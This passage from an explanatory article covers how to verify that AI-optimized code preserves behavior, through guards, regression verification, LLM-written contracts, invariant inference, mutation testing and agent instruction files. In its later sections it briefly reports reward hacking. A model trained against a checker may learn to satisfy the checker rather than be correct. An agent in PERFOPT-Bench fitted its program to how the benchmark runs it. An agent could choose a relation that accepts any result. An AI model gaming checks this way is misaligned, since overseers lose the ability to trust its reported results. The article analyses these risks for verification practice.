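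The program has to run this test on every call. Here the test looks at every order, and the original function does little more than that, so the test could cancel much of the speedup. If most of the shop's prices include cents, the function will be slower than before. A guard works best when the test takes much less time than the computation. For example, a program can check whether two arrays overlap by comparing a few addresses. With such a guard, GPT-4's vectorized loops would have been safe even for callers that pass overlapping arrays.

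If all callers can guarantee that *P* holds, the shop can drop the guard and use *g* alone. The same proof applies, but a caller that violates *P* may get a wrong result without warning.

A guard can also introduce a fault. The original function accepts a list or a generator, a Python object that supplies orders one at a time and can be read only once. If a caller passes a generator, `all_whole_dollars` uses up orders before either version of the function sees them. When every amount is a whole dollar, nothing is left, and the caller gets an empty ranking. The shop's precondition therefore requires a list. If the shop can't be sure that every caller passes one, the function can copy the orders into a list before checking them.

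### Comparing a program with its older version

So far, the shop has known its observers and what they need. Usually somebody has to find this out first.

Regression verification avoids part of the work by checking a program against its older version. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) explains the simplest form, in which a tool generates a small program that calls both versions on the same input and asserts that their results agree. A verifier then tries to prove that the assertion always holds. Researchers believe this is usually easier than proving a program correct from scratch, if the two versions are similar.

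But a plain comparison objects to every difference, including those that no caller can see. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, give this example in C:

```c
void shrink(const box_t *b, box_t *o) {
    o->w = b->w - 2;
    o->h = b->h;
}
```

The function should shrink a box's width and height by 2, but it omits the height. The new version adds `o->h = b->h - 2`. The only caller, `usable_width`, reads the width but not the height, so the fix can't affect it, yet an equality check would still reject the fix.

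Charalambous and colleagues distinguish three kinds of equivalence between old and new code. Full equivalence requires the same results on every input, "old bugs included", and termination on the same inputs. Partial equivalence requires agreement only on inputs where the old version terminates. Conditional equivalence requires agreement only on inputs where the old version already satisfied some chosen property. They use the third and relax it further, requiring the versions to agree only on what the property covers, such as the values a caller reads.

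To check this, a language model writes a contract, a short description of what the old function does. For `shrink`, the contract fixes the width and leaves the height open. A verifier then has to prove two things:

1. Every result of the old function is one that the contract allows.
2. Every result that the contract allows agrees with the new function's result on the width.

Together, the two proofs imply that the old and new functions agree on the width. The first proof fails if the model writes a false contract, and the second fails if the contract is too vague, so nobody has to trust the model.

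The researchers tested three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on 51 small C programs. Depending on the model, they obtained contracts that passed their checks for 36 to 40 of the programs. They also ran their equivalence checker on pairs of programs from an existing benchmark. It never declared two programs equivalent when they behaved differently, and it found nine pairs the benchmark had wrongly labeled as equivalent.

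The programs averaged about 20 lines, so the results are weak evidence about large ones. The method also doesn't detect a new version that runs forever where the old one finished. It protects only the callers that somebody gives it, so if a program in another repository reads the height, the fix will change what that program does.

### Inferring rules from test runs

Another approach is to watch the program run and record what is always true. Daikon, a tool that Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) describe in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, does this in four steps:

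1. It adds instructions to the program that record the values of variables whenever a function starts or ends.
2. Somebody runs the program, typically on its tests.
3. Daikon builds a long list of candidate properties from 75 templates, such as "*x* is not zero", "*x* is at most *y*" and "this list is sorted". It discards a candidate as soon as a recorded value contradicts it.
4. It removes candidates that could easily have survived by chance and those that follow from others, then reports the rest as likely invariants.

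Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a stack that stores its items in an array and always removes the newest one first. Daikon correctly reported that the position of the top item is always between −1, for an empty stack, and the last position in the array. It also incorrectly reported that items on the stack are never null. The stack accepts null items, but none of the tests had added one.

A similar tool could make the same mistake at the shop. No two customers in the tests have equal totals, so the tool might report that each total in the ranking is strictly smaller than the one before. This would be a wrong rule to give the agent, but it does show that no test includes a tie. Ernst and colleagues also recommend using invariants to find gaps in tests. The tool could not discover from these tests how the function orders tied customers. Even if the tests included ties, it would need a template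 that relates positions in the ranking to positions in the list of orders.

A language model can propose invariants that fit no template. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) describes Oca, a tool that has a model read the code and propose invariants, then runs the project's tests and discards any proposal that turns out false. For example, Spring, a Java framework, has a function that converts an object to a requested type. Oca found that the function returns the object unchanged if it already has a suitable type. Daikon reported only that the function doesn't modify one of its internal fields.

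The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which was already old and small at the time, but Oca did better than Daikon in both of these comparisons:

| | Daikon | Oca |
|---|---|---|
| Reported invariants that held only in the test runs (50 checked per tool) | 76% | 18% |
| Real bugs that violated a reported invariant (out of 25) | 4 | 9 |

The reviewers who judged the invariants didn't know which tool had produced them. But the samples are small, and Oca missed 16 of the 25 bugs. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), model-written rules in an earlier experiment caught about one in eight real bugs, including some that Daikon had missed.

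*SemLoc* (2026), a study of how to locate bugs, offers the explanation that Daikon can only generalize from what the program did, while a model produces a description of what the code should compute. Such a description helps in finding bugs but can be a disadvantage in preserving behavior. A description of what `top_customers` is for may well leave out the order of tied customers, even though the accountant's comparison depends on it.

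### Finding out what the rules leave open

A rule can be true and still protect very little. For example, the rule "any result is acceptable" never rejects a correct program, so it would get a perfect score if researchers measured only correctness. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore also makes small changes to correct outputs and counts how many of the altered outputs a rule rejects.

The rule "The ranking is sorted by total, largest first" fails this test because the ranking still satisfies it after two tied customers swap places.

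Models often write rules that are too weak. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) tests whether the rules for a function can tell correct versions from defective ones. GPT-5, since superseded, scored at most 17% on completeness for Python and 43% for Java. Proving that a program satisfies its rules doesn't reveal the problem, because a correct program also satisfies weak rules. In an example from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rule that allowed impossible results below −1. The verifier accepted the program, and only the tests revealed the weak rule.

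Mutation testing applies the same idea to a test suite. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the program and runs the tests after each one. If they still pass, the tests don't check the behavior that changed. These changes to `top_customers` would all survive the shop's tests:

| Change to the program | Why the tests still pass | Question for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of tied customers | No two customers tie | Does it matter who comes first when two customers have spent the same? |
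| Skip orders without an amount | Every order has an amount | Should a damaged order stop the ranking? |
| Add up the orders from last to first | All amounts are whole dollars | Does anyone need the last digit? |

The shop's owner can probably answer these questions in a few minutes, but would find it much harder to answer "What must this function preserve?" without examples.

If the owner doesn't know, the agent can search the repository for every use of the function and read what the calling code does with the ranking. If it has access to the billing job's code, it may find that the job doesn't handle errors and stops when one occurs. The agent can't inspect callers whose code it can't read, and by Hyrum's law a popular function will have some that rely on details nobody expected. For these callers, the developers can keep the old behavior, or announce a change and give people time to object.

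### Whether agents follow written rules

Developers can put the specification in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents read when they start work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of the instruction sets it analyzed. The rules most often concern code conventions, how to build the software and how the agent should work.

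Agents don't follow such rules reliably. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files from 268 repositories with the changes that agents later made there. They could check 2,053 instructions, of which the agents followed 54.4% in every relevant change and 37.3% in none.

These figures are rough because half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer. The researchers also checked a sample of their measuring scripts by hand, and only 71% implemented the instruction correctly.

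Many instructions can't be checked by looking at the finished code. Voria and colleagues started with 14,902 possible instructions, and only 14% of them led to a measurement. One reason is that an instruction such as "run the linter" (a tool that looks for common mistakes) leaves no trace in the files. The files also don't show whether an agent followed the instruction "Ask before changing unlisted behavior."

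In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models under controlled conditions. The strongest of these models now have successors. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower when the researchers counted only rules that went against what models do without instructions. Rules that preserve behavior may often be of this kind. For example, an agent trying to speed up a sum will tend to regroup the additions, which the shop's rule forbids. However, *Harness-IF* did not test optimization rules like this one.

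A written specification therefore needs a check for each requirement. The shop can add a test with a tie and another with a missing amount. It can also run both versions of the function on last year's orders and compare the results exactly. If the results differ, or the agent can't explain why they should agree on other inputs, the shop keeps the old one.

### Where the comparison with compilers breaks down

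Compiler writers justify assuming that undefined behavior never happens on the grounds that a C program containing it has broken a published rule. The billing job relied on an error that the function had always raised, and no rule prohibited that. So an agent can't assume that a case never occurs, or doesn't matter, just because no test or comment mentions it.

Refinement still applies, and it protects more than it does in C, because ordinary Python code has no undefined behavior for the optimizer to exploit. Some cases are borderline, such as a caller that relies on the order of elements in a set. Python's documentation doesn't guarantee that order, so the code's owner may reasonably let the agent change it. But somebody has to make that decision openly, because many C programmers were harmed by assumptions they didn't know their compiler was making.

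The shop also has an advantage over the C experts who could not agree on a friendlier dialect for everyone, because it only has to agree on rules for its own code.

Agents can also recognize what a programmer meant. An agent that reads the Linux function `tun_chr_poll` can see that the null check is in the wrong place and suggest moving it up, whereas a compiler can only keep or delete it.

But the agent is still guessing and can be wrong. It can't tell from "Return customers ranked by total spending" that another program needs the error. When an agent can't establish that a rewrite is safe, it is therefore still good practice to leave the code slow, as LLVM does, though an agent can also ask.

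The third difference is that a model can be trained against the checker, which makes checking harder. The people who wrote LLVM's passes weren't trying to get past Alive2, so their mistakes were accidents. A model rewarded whenever a checker accepts its code may learn to produce whatever the checker accepts, correct or not. For example, training wouldn't discourage a mistake in a loop iteration that the checker doesn't reach. Alive2 may therefore catch a much smaller share of such a model's mistakes than of accidental ones.

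Hidden tests help, unless the agent fits the program to the way the benchmark runs it, as one did in *PERFOPT-Bench*.

Proofs are more robust, because a sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how the model learned to write it. But someone other than the agent still has to choose the observers, relation, precondition and assumptions, as well as the reference program. Otherwise, the agent could pick a relation that accepts any result or a precondition that excludes every difficult input. The agent can safely choose the condition in a guarded replacement, because the original function handles every input that fails it and a poor choice affects only speed.

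### Old bugs and room for improvement

A developer may object that the reference program has bugs that an agent shouldn't preserve. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) warns of the same weakness in rules extracted from existing code, which may inherit the code's bugs.

The simplest answer is to fix the bug before optimizing the code. The owner reviews the fix as a deliberate change in behavior, and the fixed version becomes the new reference program. If an agent does both in one step, the old and new versions will give different results, and a reviewer can't easily tell whether the fix or a mistake in the optimization caused the difference.

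The review matters because callers may already compensate for the bug. Suppose a programmer noticed that `shrink` doesn't reduce the height and wrote code to subtract the missing 2. After the fix, the 2 is subtracted twice and the boxes are too small.

When it isn't practical to separate the two steps, conditional equivalence is a compromise. The owner states which property the old version sometimes violates, and the new version must match the old one wherever the old one satisfies that property. This works only if the owner can describe the bug precisely. An instruction like "Fix anything that looks wrong" would let the agent decide that a missing amount should not stop the billing job.

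An agent that has to preserve behavior can still improve code because the specification, as with compilers, covers only what its observers can see. Even strict equality leaves a lot of room for improvement, as the proved rewrite of the longest-increasing-subsequence function showed.

A strict default still rules out some faster code. Splitting the orders by customer may be slower than the agent's original plan, especially if one customer placed most of them. Some shops would accept a change in the last digit in exchange for more speed, so the agent can report how much time regrouping the additions would save, and that some totals would change in the last digit and customers with nearly equal totals might change places. If the shop agrees, it adds the exception to the relation, and the next agent doesn't have to ask.
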